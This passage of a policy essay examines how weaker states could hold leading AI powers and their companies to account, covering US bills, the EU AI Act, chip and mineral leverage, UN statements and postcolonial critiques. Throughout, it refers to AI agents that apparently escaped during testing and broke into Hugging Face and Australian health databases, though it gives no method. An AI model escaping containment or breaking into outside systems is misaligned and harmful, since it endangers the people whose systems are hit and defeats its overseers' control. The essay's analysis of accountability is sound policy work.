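In a letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), campaign groups objected that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They wanted the government to set binding standards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

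| Proposal | Who would test the models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

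The FRONTIER Act leaves the most responsibility with the companies, while the SAFE AI Act comes closest to making both the company and the state responsible. Its liability rule would suit the Australian case well if foreign victims could use it. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would have come too late for the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents escaped during testing and at least one of the models was internal. Even the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would need to secure their own tests.

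Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. The act has one Republican backer, and the other proposals have none. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found that none of the eleven had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. Australia can't rely on any of these measures for now.

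### China's closer hold on its companies

China's government has more direct ways to control its technology companies. The Communist Party has committees inside most large private firms, and state investors hold small stakes with special rights, known as "golden shares", in some subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. In November 2020 regulators halted what would have been the largest stock-market listing in history, that of Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. An American company in that position could have challenged the decision in court and might well have won.

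A Party committee or a golden share doesn't by itself make a company's conduct attributable to China under Article 8, which requires the state to have instructed or controlled that conduct. But a government that can stop a dangerous project with a phone call has less excuse for letting it continue, so on this point China should answer for more than the United States.

Beijing's control isn't complete. If the American account is right, its regulators didn't stop Kimi from sending sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and they can't recall an open-weight model once people abroad have downloaded it. Foreigners also have fewer ways to find out whether Beijing is using its control to protect them. Chinese prosecutors can bring public-interest cases, but they work under the Party's leadership, so an AI company with friends in the Party would have little reason to fear a lawsuit like California's.

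### Managing without control

A state can manage a danger only if it can decide, at least roughly, how much of it there will be. Suppose Australia asked Washington to promise that no American AI agent would enter Australian health systems again. Under the voluntary arrangements of December 2026, Washington could do little more than pass the request to the companies. According to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI and "watch it closely through the Department of Justice". Prosecutors can punish a company after an attack, but that is different from controlling how much risk it takes.

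It matters whether a state is unable or unwilling to govern its companies. A state that is unable has nothing to offer in return for special privileges, because it can't keep its promises about AI. The United States is closer to unwilling. It ruled out compulsory licensing in June, but it has restricted Anthropic's frontier models by order, so it can evidently act when it wants to. That capacity gives it a duty to protect people from its companies. But if great powers keep their privileges only while they perform their duties, a state that declines this duty can't claim the privileges attached to it.

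A defender could reply that governments often manage things through private companies. The American aviation regulator, for example, lets Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying its aircraft. Delegation can work if the regulator learns about problems in time and can take back control. In March 2019, after Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, the United States grounded the model two days after China did and later than most of Europe. Other countries could at least close their own airspace to the plane, but they can't shut down an AI model running in a data centre in Virginia. As in finance, a government that delegates too much may also leave nobody clearly in charge.

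Even if a state had permission to impose risk, it would still have to pass that permission on to its companies. Letters of marque, which governments once issued to let private captains attack enemy ships, are a partial precedent. The letter specified whose ships a captain could seize, he usually had to post a bond, and a court reviewed his captures. A leading AI state could similarly license OpenAI to run certain risks in the interest of international order. But a company exercising such public authority would arguably fall under Article 5, so its conduct would count as the state's. If the United States treats OpenAI as its deputy to claim a great power's privileges, it can't also treat OpenAI as a private company when an agent breaks into an Australian database.

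### Whether companies are more responsive than governments

Perhaps the companies deserve more trust than the governments. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused while Congress was still drafting bills. Altman took Albanese's complaint himself, and OpenAI let in outside investigators though no law required it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how good practice can spread without a law. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

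This probably does some good, but Amodei concedes that a company raises other companies' standards more when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a poor trade, because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. The companies also lobby. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill the company had circulated in Congress was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act then under discussion, and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Six weeks after the draft leaked, Amodei was asking for embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI research and a federal law that left states free to go further. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. The company may have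 changed its position in response to criticism, which would count in its favour.

It matters more whom the companies respond to. An engineer with several job offers, a large customer, or an attorney general with subpoena power can influence Anthropic's safety policy. A nurse in La Paz has no such influence, although the same accident could kill her. Even Australia, a rich American ally, learned of the break-in from a message to a general inbox.

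If the companies are more responsive than governments, other countries have a reason to deal with them directly, as Albanese did. But that responsiveness does not entitle the United States to decide how much danger those countries should accept.

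## How weaker states can hold leading AI powers to account

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define accountability as a relationship in which some actors have the right to hold others to standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they haven't. Both sides also have to accept the standards and each other's authority. Bombing another state therefore doesn't hold it to account, even if the attacker's president says it does, and neither does bargaining with it over tariffs. When Sam Altman took Anthony Albanese's call, Albanese couldn't hold OpenAI to account because he had no agreed standard to judge it by and no penalty ready if Altman's answer was poor.

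### Who is entitled to judge

Grant and Keohane describe two models of who may hold the powerful to account: those who entrusted them with power (the *delegation* model) or those whom their actions affect (the *participation* model). The World Bank answers to the governments that created and fund it, above all the United States, but its critics think it should answer to the poor people its projects affect, such as villagers who might be harmed by a dam that the US Treasury supports.

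The delegation model fits bystander states poorly, because they never gave the United States or China any power over AI. If only those who delegate power could judge its use, a state that never sought permission would not be accountable to anyone abroad. Grant and Keohane warn that the model overlooks states and companies, most of which never received their power from anyone. The model is also awkward for defenders of AI privileges, because if other states did confer a managing role on the United States, they would gain a right to supervise how it performed that role.

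Bystanders therefore have to rely mainly on participation, but being affected by a decision doesn't always seem to entitle someone to a say in it. OPEC, the oil exporters' group, affects everyone who buys petrol, yet few people think every driver should have a say in its meetings. Being endangered arguably gives someone a stronger claim than paying a higher price. But the billions of people with such a claim over frontier AI have no worldwide electorate through which to press it, so their governments have to represent them, often imperfectly.

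### Seven mechanisms

Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms of accountability that already operate in world politics. Applied to frontier AI, they look roughly like this:

| Mechanism | Who could use it | Cost to the state or company | How soon | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: superiors discipline subordinates | Company managers and the home government, but no foreign state | Lost jobs or authority | Days | Either |
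| Supervisory: one body oversees another | Nobody abroad yet; an international inspectorate could | Limits on training or release | Years to set up | Before |
| Fiscal: funders withhold money | No bystander state, since none funds Washington or Beijing | Smaller budgets | No prospect | Either |
| Legal: courts apply rules | Injured states and people, where a court has jurisdiction | Damages, court orders, an adverse finding | Usually years | Mostly after |
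| Market: customers, investors and suppliers withdraw | The EU, chip-equipment makers, mineral producers, shareholders | Lost sales, scarcer parts, dearer capital | Months to years | Either |
| Peer: counterparts refuse to cooperate | Allied governments, other companies | Lost support | Weeks to months | Either |
| Reputational: the public thinks worse of someone | Anyone with credible information | Lost trust | Days | Mostly after |

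Hierarchical, supervisory and fiscal accountability mainly constrain weaker states. A government that needs an IMF loan has to accept the IMF's supervision, but the United States doesn't need one. The Security Council could in principle supervise the two leading AI states, but both have a veto. Funding also tends to give the United States leverage over the UN, since it is supposed to pay about a fifth of the regular budget and can withhold the money.

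According to Grant and Keohane, peer and reputational pressure is the only foreign pressure that great powers consistently face, and they can often ignore it. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia said that an attack on Iraq would not be legitimate, but the United States attacked anyway. The main exception is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rulings bind even its strongest members.

Brazil complained in 2002 that American cotton subsidies broke WTO rules, and it won. In 2009 arbitrators let it retaliate, and it threatened to suspend American patents and copyrights as well as raise tariffs. The United States agreed to pay $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers while it went on subsidising its own, and then another $300 million in 2014 to end the dispute. Growers in Mali and Burkina Faso, whom the subsidies also hurt, got nothing from the settlement, and their countries'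 markets were too small for retaliation to put much pressure on the United States. Since 2019 the United States has paralysed the WTO's appeals body by blocking new judges.

No court has comparable power over AI. Even if one did, Brazil's experience suggests that a rich state might pay for permission to continue, and that the money would go to whichever states could retaliate.

### The rule against harming other countries

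The United States helped establish the legal rule that bystander states would now use against it. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail in British Columbia drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The smelter belonged to a private company, but an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible. The tribunal declared in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, where clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury.

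The tribunal awarded only $78,000 for damage since 1932, on top of $350,000 for earlier damage. It also limited the smelter's emissions and required instruments to monitor them, which probably mattered more to the farmers. Legal accountability can therefore prevent later harm, though here it took well over a decade.

The International Court of Justice broadened the principle in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters killed 44 British sailors. The Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, even though the Court didn't find that Albania had laid them. Albania didn't settle the resulting debt until the 1990s. If the same principle applies to software, a government that knew an AI agent was loose in foreign computers and failed to warn anyone would be responsible on similar grounds.

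In July 2025 the Court applied the no-harm rule to climate change in a unanimous advisory opinion. The General Assembly had requested the opinion in March 2023, after a campaign led by small island states. The American Society of International Law notes that only four earlier advisory opinions were unanimous. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*, states must act with "due diligence" to protect the climate, which includes regulating private companies.

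The duty to prevent significant cross-border harm to the climate is also owed to the international community as a whole, as Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains. A state can therefore object to a breach without being its main victim, though it can't collect damages for losses it didn't suffer. If the duty to prevent harm from AI were owed in the same way, Bolivia could object to an American laboratory's reckless failure to contain its AI systems before any Bolivian was hurt.

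Some high-emitting countries argued that the climate treaties took precedence in defining what they owed, but the International Court of Justice rejected this, according to IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025). By analogy, the United States and China couldn't assume that a limited agreement between them, such as their incident channel, had replaced their older duties to everyone else.

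The opinion is a limited precedent because it isn't binding and didn't determine the responsibility of any individual state. It also concerned greenhouse gases, and it is unsettled whether the customary rule covers damage to a hospital's records. In 2015, a UN group that included American and Chinese experts agreed that states shouldn't knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts in cyberspace, but it called this a voluntary norm.

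Weaker states could also invoke human rights law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a state must address threats that arise on its territory and endanger the lives of people elsewhere, including threats from AI development. It relies partly on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which accepted that states can be responsible for serious environmental damage that harms people abroad. The United States would probably resist this argument, since it has long denied that its main human rights treaty protects people outside its territory.

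### What due diligence would require

Due diligence is a duty to take reasonable care. A government wouldn't breach it just because an AI agent escaped, but it would have to show that it had done what it reasonably could beforehand. For frontier AI, this would presumably mean knowing which companies train the most capable models, requiring them to test their containment, having the legal power to stop a dangerous run, and warning affected countries quickly.

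The standard rises with a state's resources and knowledge. After the agent incidents of 2026, no government can claim that such escapes are unforeseeable. A government that relies on its companies' promises when it could bind them by law will have trouble showing that it did what it could. Special capacity would therefore require the United States to take more care than Norway, which is almost the opposite of the conclusion a defender of AI privileges needs.

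Weaker states would have difficulty getting a court to rule against a leading AI power. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, during the Nicaragua case, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. The Trail Smelter arbitration took place because the United States and Canada both agreed to it.

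Individual victims face a similar problem in national courts. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim didn't go ahead, but it raised hard questions about which country's courts could hear it and which country's law they should apply.

Proving causation would be harder still in a large accident. Trail involved one smelter and one valley, but if several agents exploit the same flaw, or an attacker uses a modified model, a health ministry may know only that its records are gone, while the company it wants to sue holds the logs needed to explain why. Courts can shift some of this burden. Tran discusses reforms that would presume an AI system was defective unless its maker proved otherwise. This seems fair when the maker holds nearly all the evidence.

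An advisory opinion does not require the consent of the states concerned, since the General Assembly can request one by vote. The 117 votes for the UN's scientific panel suggest that a majority for such a request might exist. The climate opinion took 28 months, so on the same timetable a request made in January 2027 would be answered in May 2029. This would be far too slow for any particular model, but perhaps quick enough for a standard that later models had to meet.

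### Europe's market

The European Union can act sooner. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and as a last resort it can restrict a model's sale in Europe. Strictly speaking, this is legal accountability, but the law has force in California because American companies want European customers.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped during testing and hacked other organisations. The investigations could open in December or January. So far the Commission has confirmed only that it asked for information and is assessing the replies. It asked, among other things, whether the agents had reached any organisations based in the EU.

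The maximum fine is 3 per cent of yearly sales, so a company that sold $10 billion a year would pay at most $300 million. A board would take a fine that large seriously, but a company that expects to gain billions from being first might treat it as a business expense, and losing access to the European market would do it more harm.

The Act may not cover the conduct that matters most, however, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk. If the companies successfully argue that the Act does not cover these tests, Europe will be able to regulate the models they sell but not the more capable ones they keep in the laboratory.

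People outside Europe would benefit from only some remedies. If OpenAI secured its test environments to satisfy the European Commission, people in Peru would be safer too, since the company would be unlikely to build separate environments for each market. If it only removed a dangerous feature from the European version of a model, Peruvians would gain nothing. Peru could try to use Europe's leverage by refusing to buy any model that the Commission had found unsafe, which would save it the expense of running its own tests.

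Europe also risks retaliation when it uses its leverage. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The European Union, with 450 million people, can withstand tariffs better than Peru can, but it still has to take the threat into account.

A government that owns shares in an AI company could question it even before a model is trained. MGX, an investment fund backed by Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI in 2024. But Grant and Keohane doubt that shareholders will object when a firm profits at outsiders' expense, and a government that held shares would profit too.

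### Chip machines and cobalt

The Netherlands has a more unusual form of leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, though it depends on mirrors from the German company Zeiss. The Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019, largely because Washington asked it to, so it has experience using this leverage. It could in theory also withhold the machines from chip factories that serve American AI companies.

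A Dutch refusal to sell new chipmaking machines would work before harm occurred, but slowly. Chips already in data centres would keep running, and the shortage might take a year or more to have an effect. Refusing to service existing machines would work faster but would disrupt the supply of phones, cars and medical equipment worldwide. The United States could also retaliate directly, because ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego. The threat is therefore mainly useful for getting the Dutch a seat in negotiations, and they would be unlikely to carry it out.

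Mineral producers have less leverage than their share of the world's mines suggests. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which goes mainly into batteries, including some of the backup batteries in data centres. Congo can still raise costs for buyers. It suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, and by the end of the year the price had roughly doubled.

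If Congo cut off cobalt exports to put pressure on American AI companies, most of the harm would fall on others. Chinese companies own many of the Congolese mines and refine most of the cobalt, so they would be hurt before any American laboratory was. Car makers would be hurt more than either. AI companies spend far more on chips than on batteries, and they could pay the higher price or buy batteries without cobalt. Congo also needs the export revenue and has relied on American mediation in its conflict with Rwanda.

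South Africa, which mines most of the world's platinum, has similar problems. Producers could have more leverage if they acted together, especially if countries that supply different critical inputs made the same demand. But bargaining becomes accountability only when it enforces a known standard. Restricting cobalt to get a better price would not meet that test, but Congo would be holding other countries to a rule if it promised normal supplies to every country that reported serious AI incidents.

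### What governments asked for in September 2026

Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, came close to making this connection at the General Assembly. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that she tied AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt. She also backed the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a proposed fund to help poorer countries build capacity, and warned that the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to have a stake in shaping the rules, and linked this to processing more of its minerals at home. Both asked for a share of AI's benefits at least as much as for protection from its risks.

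Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, expressed the participation model closely when she argued that AI will affect every state and so "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Barbados has no cobalt or chip machines to withhold, so her argument had to rest solely on its exposure to AI's effects. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, made the most concrete legal proposal of the four, a UN convention on AI. Other governments, including those of Pakistan, Nigeria and India, worried more that controls might keep them from using or developing the technology.

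A convention could take years, and the leading AI states might refuse to join, but it could still have some effect on them. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but for many years it moved its own policy closer to the treaty. Then in 2024 it sent such mines to Ukraine. This is roughly what one would expect from reputational pressure, which influences a great power's policy until that state badly wants to do otherwise.

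Finland and Norway tried to build a standard more quickly. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, made three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
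3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

The 22 leaders who signed came from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Australia, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Türkiye. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. None of the Security Council's permanent members, which include both leading AI states, was on the original list.

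*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) recounts how Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, about a plan to call for AI controls. Carney agreed within ten minutes. Peer pressure can evidently start quickly, but the call imposes no penalty, and agreeing to "explore" an institution doesn't commit anyone to creating one. The call's demand for tests before release also wouldn't cover an agent that escapes during the tests.

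The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 9 November (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) went further in one respect, because companies signed it too. Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a common format. The developers committed to shutdown mechanisms that also work during training and internal use. The governments recognised a need for laws that settle who must answer for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

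Sierra Leone, which has almost no AI industry, signed and so now has a public promise from two leading American developers. If OpenAI breaks that promise, Sierra Leone can't impose a fine, but it can cite a standard that OpenAI accepted, which Albanese couldn't do in September. Google and Meta didn't sign, and neither did any Chinese company or the government of either leading AI state.

### Why reliable information matters

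Governments can't use any of these standards unless they find out what happened. Accountability needs standards, sanctions and information, and Grant and Keohane think information may be the easiest of the three to supply. The UN's scientific panel has begun to supply it. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the panel published an account of the attack on Hugging Face as the General Assembly opened in September. This drew attention to the problem, but only after the attack.

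The panel's findings might eventually matter more in court than in the news. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice took many of its facts from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. If the AI panel established that a certain kind of containment was inadequate, a state that allowed its use could no longer plausibly claim it did not know. The findings could therefore raise the standard of due diligence before anyone had been hurt.

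Critics also need to make accurate accusations. In 1995 the campaign group Greenpeace accused Shell of planning to sink an oil installation with 5,000 tons of oil on board. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation before Greenpeace admitted that its estimate was far too high. A government that blamed an American laboratory for an ordinary criminal's attack would make its next complaint easier to dismiss. China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Emmanuel Macron wants countries to be able to audit AI models themselves instead of depending on a few private companies. Most countries can't afford to do this alone, but a regional group might be able to.

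The Global Dialogue gives governments a regular occasion to use what they learn. They could ask each leading AI state to list its companies' serious incidents since the last session and explain what has changed. The United States could refuse to answer, but its refusal would be public. A government can make this request next spring without waiting for a treaty.

### The less accountable rival

Støre told Zeff and colleagues that he hears from the American president that only beating China matters. There is a serious argument behind this attitude. Suppose Europe fines OpenAI, California sues it and Australia considers charges, while a Chinese laboratory with the same problem tells only its own regulators. The developer that disclosed more would then face the heavier penalties, which might help the less accountable one take the lead.

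Many of the demands would hardly slow anyone down, which partly answers the objection. For example, promptly warning Australia about the break-in would barely have delayed OpenAI's research. Mandatory testing does take time. If a test delays each release by a month but the company trains its next model meanwhile, a six-month lead shrinks to five months and stays there. If each test also holds up the next model, six releases would use up the whole lead. So the objection has some force against rules that stop all work during a test, but much less against rules that let work continue under good containment.

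Foreign governments can also apply most of these mechanisms to China. The AI Act covers Chinese models sold in Europe, and the Dutch already restrict China's access to chipmaking machines far more than America's. Because China is harder to investigate, governments have good reason to demand more disclosure from it, but this does not justify letting American companies disclose less.

The objection also undermines the American claim to be the safer leader, which depends on American companies being answerable to others. If the government shields those companies from foreign regulators and leaves their testing voluntary, a Peruvian has less reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. Domestic accountability doesn't replace accountability to foreigners either. Grant and Keohane point out that democratic states favour their own citizens, and that the mechanisms that make a government responsive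 to voters can work against foreigners.

The worry about punishing disclosure is the hardest to answer. Bad publicity can make organisations too cautious. Grant and Keohane suspect that the World Bank became reluctant to build even worthwhile dams after critics attacked its earlier ones. In AI, bad publicity could instead make companies more secretive. Regulators could reduce this danger by penalising companies much more heavily for concealing an accident than for the accident itself, and by giving them credit for a warning within, say, 24 hours.

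Some limits, such as a long halt to training, would make a leading state lose its lead if it adopted them alone. Bystanders can reasonably ask both leading AI states to accept these limits, with each state's obligation starting only when the other's does. If Washington says that it would accept such a limit but that Beijing won't, other governments can make Beijing the same offer and publish its reply.

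## The postcolonial objection that responsibility justifies hierarchy

Postcolonial critics, who study how empire shaped today's politics and law, object to the idea that great powers have a special role at all. By contrast, a state that holds the United States to account for how it plays that role accepts that the role exists. The critics point out that strong states have often claimed responsibility for other peoples, and that the claim usually gave them power over the people they were supposed to look after. If the same is true of AI, the argument for AI privileges has a basic problem, because the special duties it relies on may be little more than an excuse for the privileges.

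### The standard of civilisation

Nineteenth-century European lawyers held that only "civilised" states could be full members of international society. Gerrit Gong gave the classic account in *The Standard of "Civilization" in International Society* (1984). To count as civilised, a state had to protect foreigners' lives and property, run an organised government with proper courts, maintain diplomatic relations, follow international law, and avoid customs that Europeans found repugnant, such as polygamy. E-International Relations' *Civilizations and Global Hierarchies* quotes Gong's comparison of international society to a club with standards for deciding whom to invite.

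A country that failed the standard of civilisation could face coercion as well as exclusion. It might have to sign treaties at gunpoint, let European consuls try Europeans accused of crimes on its soil, or become a colony. *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept* adds that nobody ever codified the criteria, and that in practice Europeans applied whatever forms of government prevailed in Europe at the time. A country could therefore reform for decades without knowing whether it had met the standard.

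Japan did pass, and Bull recounts in "The Revolt against the West", a late essay that Bell and Thatcher reprint, that it freed itself from foreign courts in the 1890s. In 1900 it joined the international army that crushed the Boxer Rising in China, although the Chinese empress had asked for Asian unity against the West. Japan went on to impose unequal treaties of its own on Korea and China. Its promotion changed who was at the top of the hierarchy but did not end it.

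In *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005), the legal scholar Antony Anghie goes further than Gong. He argues that Europeans developed much of the idea of sovereignty in their dealings with colonised peoples, by describing those peoples as backward and then claiming the authority to correct them. The usual account is that Europeans developed the idea among themselves and later extended it to everyone else. A leading AI state could do something similar to what Anghie describes if it defined a "responsible" country as one that resembled itself, and then offered to supervise the rest.

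### A sacred trust

After the First World War, the victors placed Germany's colonies and the Arab lands of the Ottoman Empire under *mandates*. Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant called the well-being of the peoples there "a sacred trust of civilisation" and put them under the "tutelage" of advanced nations, which were supposed to be suited to the task by their resources, experience or geographical position. Like Xi's remark at the White House, Article 22 based responsibility mainly on capacity.

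The Covenant promised that the wishes of the former Ottoman peoples would be "a principal consideration" in choosing their trustee. In 1919 an American commission toured Syria and found that most people wanted independence, would accept American or possibly British help, and strongly opposed French rule. France got the mandate anyway, and took Damascus by force in July 1920. The Covenant made no such promise to the mandate peoples of Africa and the Pacific.

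The mandates did make colonial rule somewhat more accountable. Each trustee had to report every year to a commission in Geneva, which could embarrass it by publishing criticism. But inhabitants had to send their petitions through the government they were complaining about, and the commission never inspected the territories. When French forces shelled Damascus in 1925, the commission criticised France but left it in charge.

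It was also unclear who could enforce the trust. In 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, sued South Africa for extending apartheid to its mandate in South West Africa. The International Court of Justice split evenly in 1966, and its president's casting vote decided that individual states had no legal right to enforce the trustee's duties towards the inhabitants. The General Assembly ended the mandate that year, but the territory, now Namibia, became independent only in 1990. The trustee's written duties gave the inhabitants little protection because they had no way of enforcing them.

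E-International Relations notes that the mandates at least offered the prospect of eventual membership of international society, which the empires had previously denied their colonies. But most people at the time expected this to take many decades, if not centuries. The trustees had a large say in deciding when their wards were ready, and they had reasons to keep them waiting.

In *Between Anarchy and Society* (2003), William Bain traces the idea of trusteeship back to eighteenth-century arguments about the East India Company, a private firm that ruled much of India. He objects that even a kind trustee decides what is good for other adults as if they were children, which is hard to reconcile with treating them as equals. On this view, even if the US government correctly calculated that new medicines were worth a certain risk to Nigerians, it would have made a decision that belonged to Nigerians.

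Great powers have tried gentler versions of this more recently. Friedmann describes how the European Union invited China in 2007–08 to cooperate on Africa's development, in a plan that treated only Africa as a participant to be managed. China must have looked irresponsible by the EU's own standards on human rights and good governance, but it apparently had too much influence in Africa to leave out, so its power mattered more than its responsibility.

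### Bull and the revolt against the West

In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), Gerry Simpson uses the term "legalised hegemony" for arrangements in which a few great powers hold legal privileges that other states acknowledge, while treating one another roughly as equals. He traces these arrangements from the Congress of Vienna to the UN Security Council. Bull would have accepted most of this as a description. But Simpson also pairs the great powers' extra rights with the practice of declaring some states outlaws and giving them fewer rights than everyone else. A government that claimed to manage AI would probably want to do both, by exempting its own laboratories and deciding which countries were too dangerous to have chips.

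*Bull's political vision* (Humphreys, 2017) quotes a passage from *The Anarchical Society* in which Bull lists the revolt of non-European peoples against Western dominance among the things that had weakened international society. His view had changed by the time of his Hagey Lectures, six years after *The Anarchical Society*, where he argued that the measures needed for justice in the Third World would also do the most for order in the long run.

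In "The Revolt against the West", Bull writes that European and other Western states had made the international law of 1900, and had made much of it to serve their own interests. For example, it upheld treaties that weaker states had signed under duress and let states go to war more or less as they liked. Asians and Africans had to live under these rules without having agreed to them. In response, they fought for equal sovereignty, independence, racial equality, economic justice and finally cultural liberation.

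Two of his explanations for the revolt's success are relevant to AI. He argued that the colonial powers gave up their empires only after defeats in places like Indonesia and Algeria, not simply by choice. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade the leading AI states to give up a privilege. He also thought that divisions among the powerful states had helped weaker ones, since the Soviet Union and the West checked each other's interventions and poorer countries could seek support from either. In 1900, by contrast, the powers had sent a joint army to China. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing might therefore make Nigerians safer while leaving their government with less room to bargain.

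Critics still find Bull's history too complacent. Linklater observes in *The English School Conception of International Society* that leading members of the school expressed satisfaction that non-Western peoples had accepted Western principles of order. Humphreys reports Mustapha Pasha's complaint that Bull's account of Third World demands for justice deals inadequately with the legacy of empire. Bull and his co-editor Adam Watson, quoted in E-International Relations, answered this kind of criticism by saying that "the historical record itself" was Eurocentric, not their perspective.

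That reply is only partly right. Europeans did conquer most of the world, and a history that left this out would be worse. But if a historian describes what happened mainly as a society admitting new members, the conquests start to look like part of the admission process. The criticism applies less to Bull's late essay, where he says plainly that the United States, Russia and the Latin American republics all grew by subjugating the people who already lived there.

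### The charge of nuclear apartheid

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, defended the tests that autumn in a *Foreign Affairs* article called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He objected that five states meant to keep their weapons indefinitely while denying them to everyone else, an inequality built into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He asked why deterrence wouldn't work in India if it worked in the West.

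This is a strong argument against inconsistency, but it would be consistent either to forbid the weapons to every state or to allow them to every state. India said it preferred a universal ban but acted as if any state could have them. Pakistan tested its own weapons within three weeks, and the new equality between the two countries did not make people in Nepal any safer. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India, but not Pakistan, from their ban on civilian nuclear trade with countries outside the treaty. India had moved up the hierarchy, somewhat as Japan had a century earlier.

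Anyone who complains about an unequal right to endanger people should say whether they want to abolish the right or share it. Bystanders generally have good reason to want it abolished.

### Gatekeeping, paranoia and national models

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, raised the AI version of this objection at the Security Council's September briefing. He warned that efforts to pace the frontier should not become a new form of gatekeeping, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). If a few states set the pace and restricted everyone else, he argued, a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion. Pakistan had made a similar point a year earlier, when its defence minister told a Council debate that AI must not become a "technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated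 under UN charter*.

A recent example for Dar to worry about was the Biden administration's January 2025 rule that sorted countries into three groups for buying advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies could buy almost freely, countries like China could buy hardly any, and most others, including India, Pakistan and Nigeria, faced caps. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before it took full effect, but it showed how easily one government could sort other countries this way.

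Dar objected to who would set limits on AI, not to limits themselves. He wanted humans to control how fast AI's capabilities grow, and he wanted restraint in military uses. But he told the Council that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so decisions about managing them could not rest with "a handful of companies or capitals".

Nigeria was more impatient with talk of danger. Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026) includes the line "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia". The address compares AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's, and attributes much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between people. The comparison works fairly well for misuse but badly for loss of control, since a knife can't act on its own.

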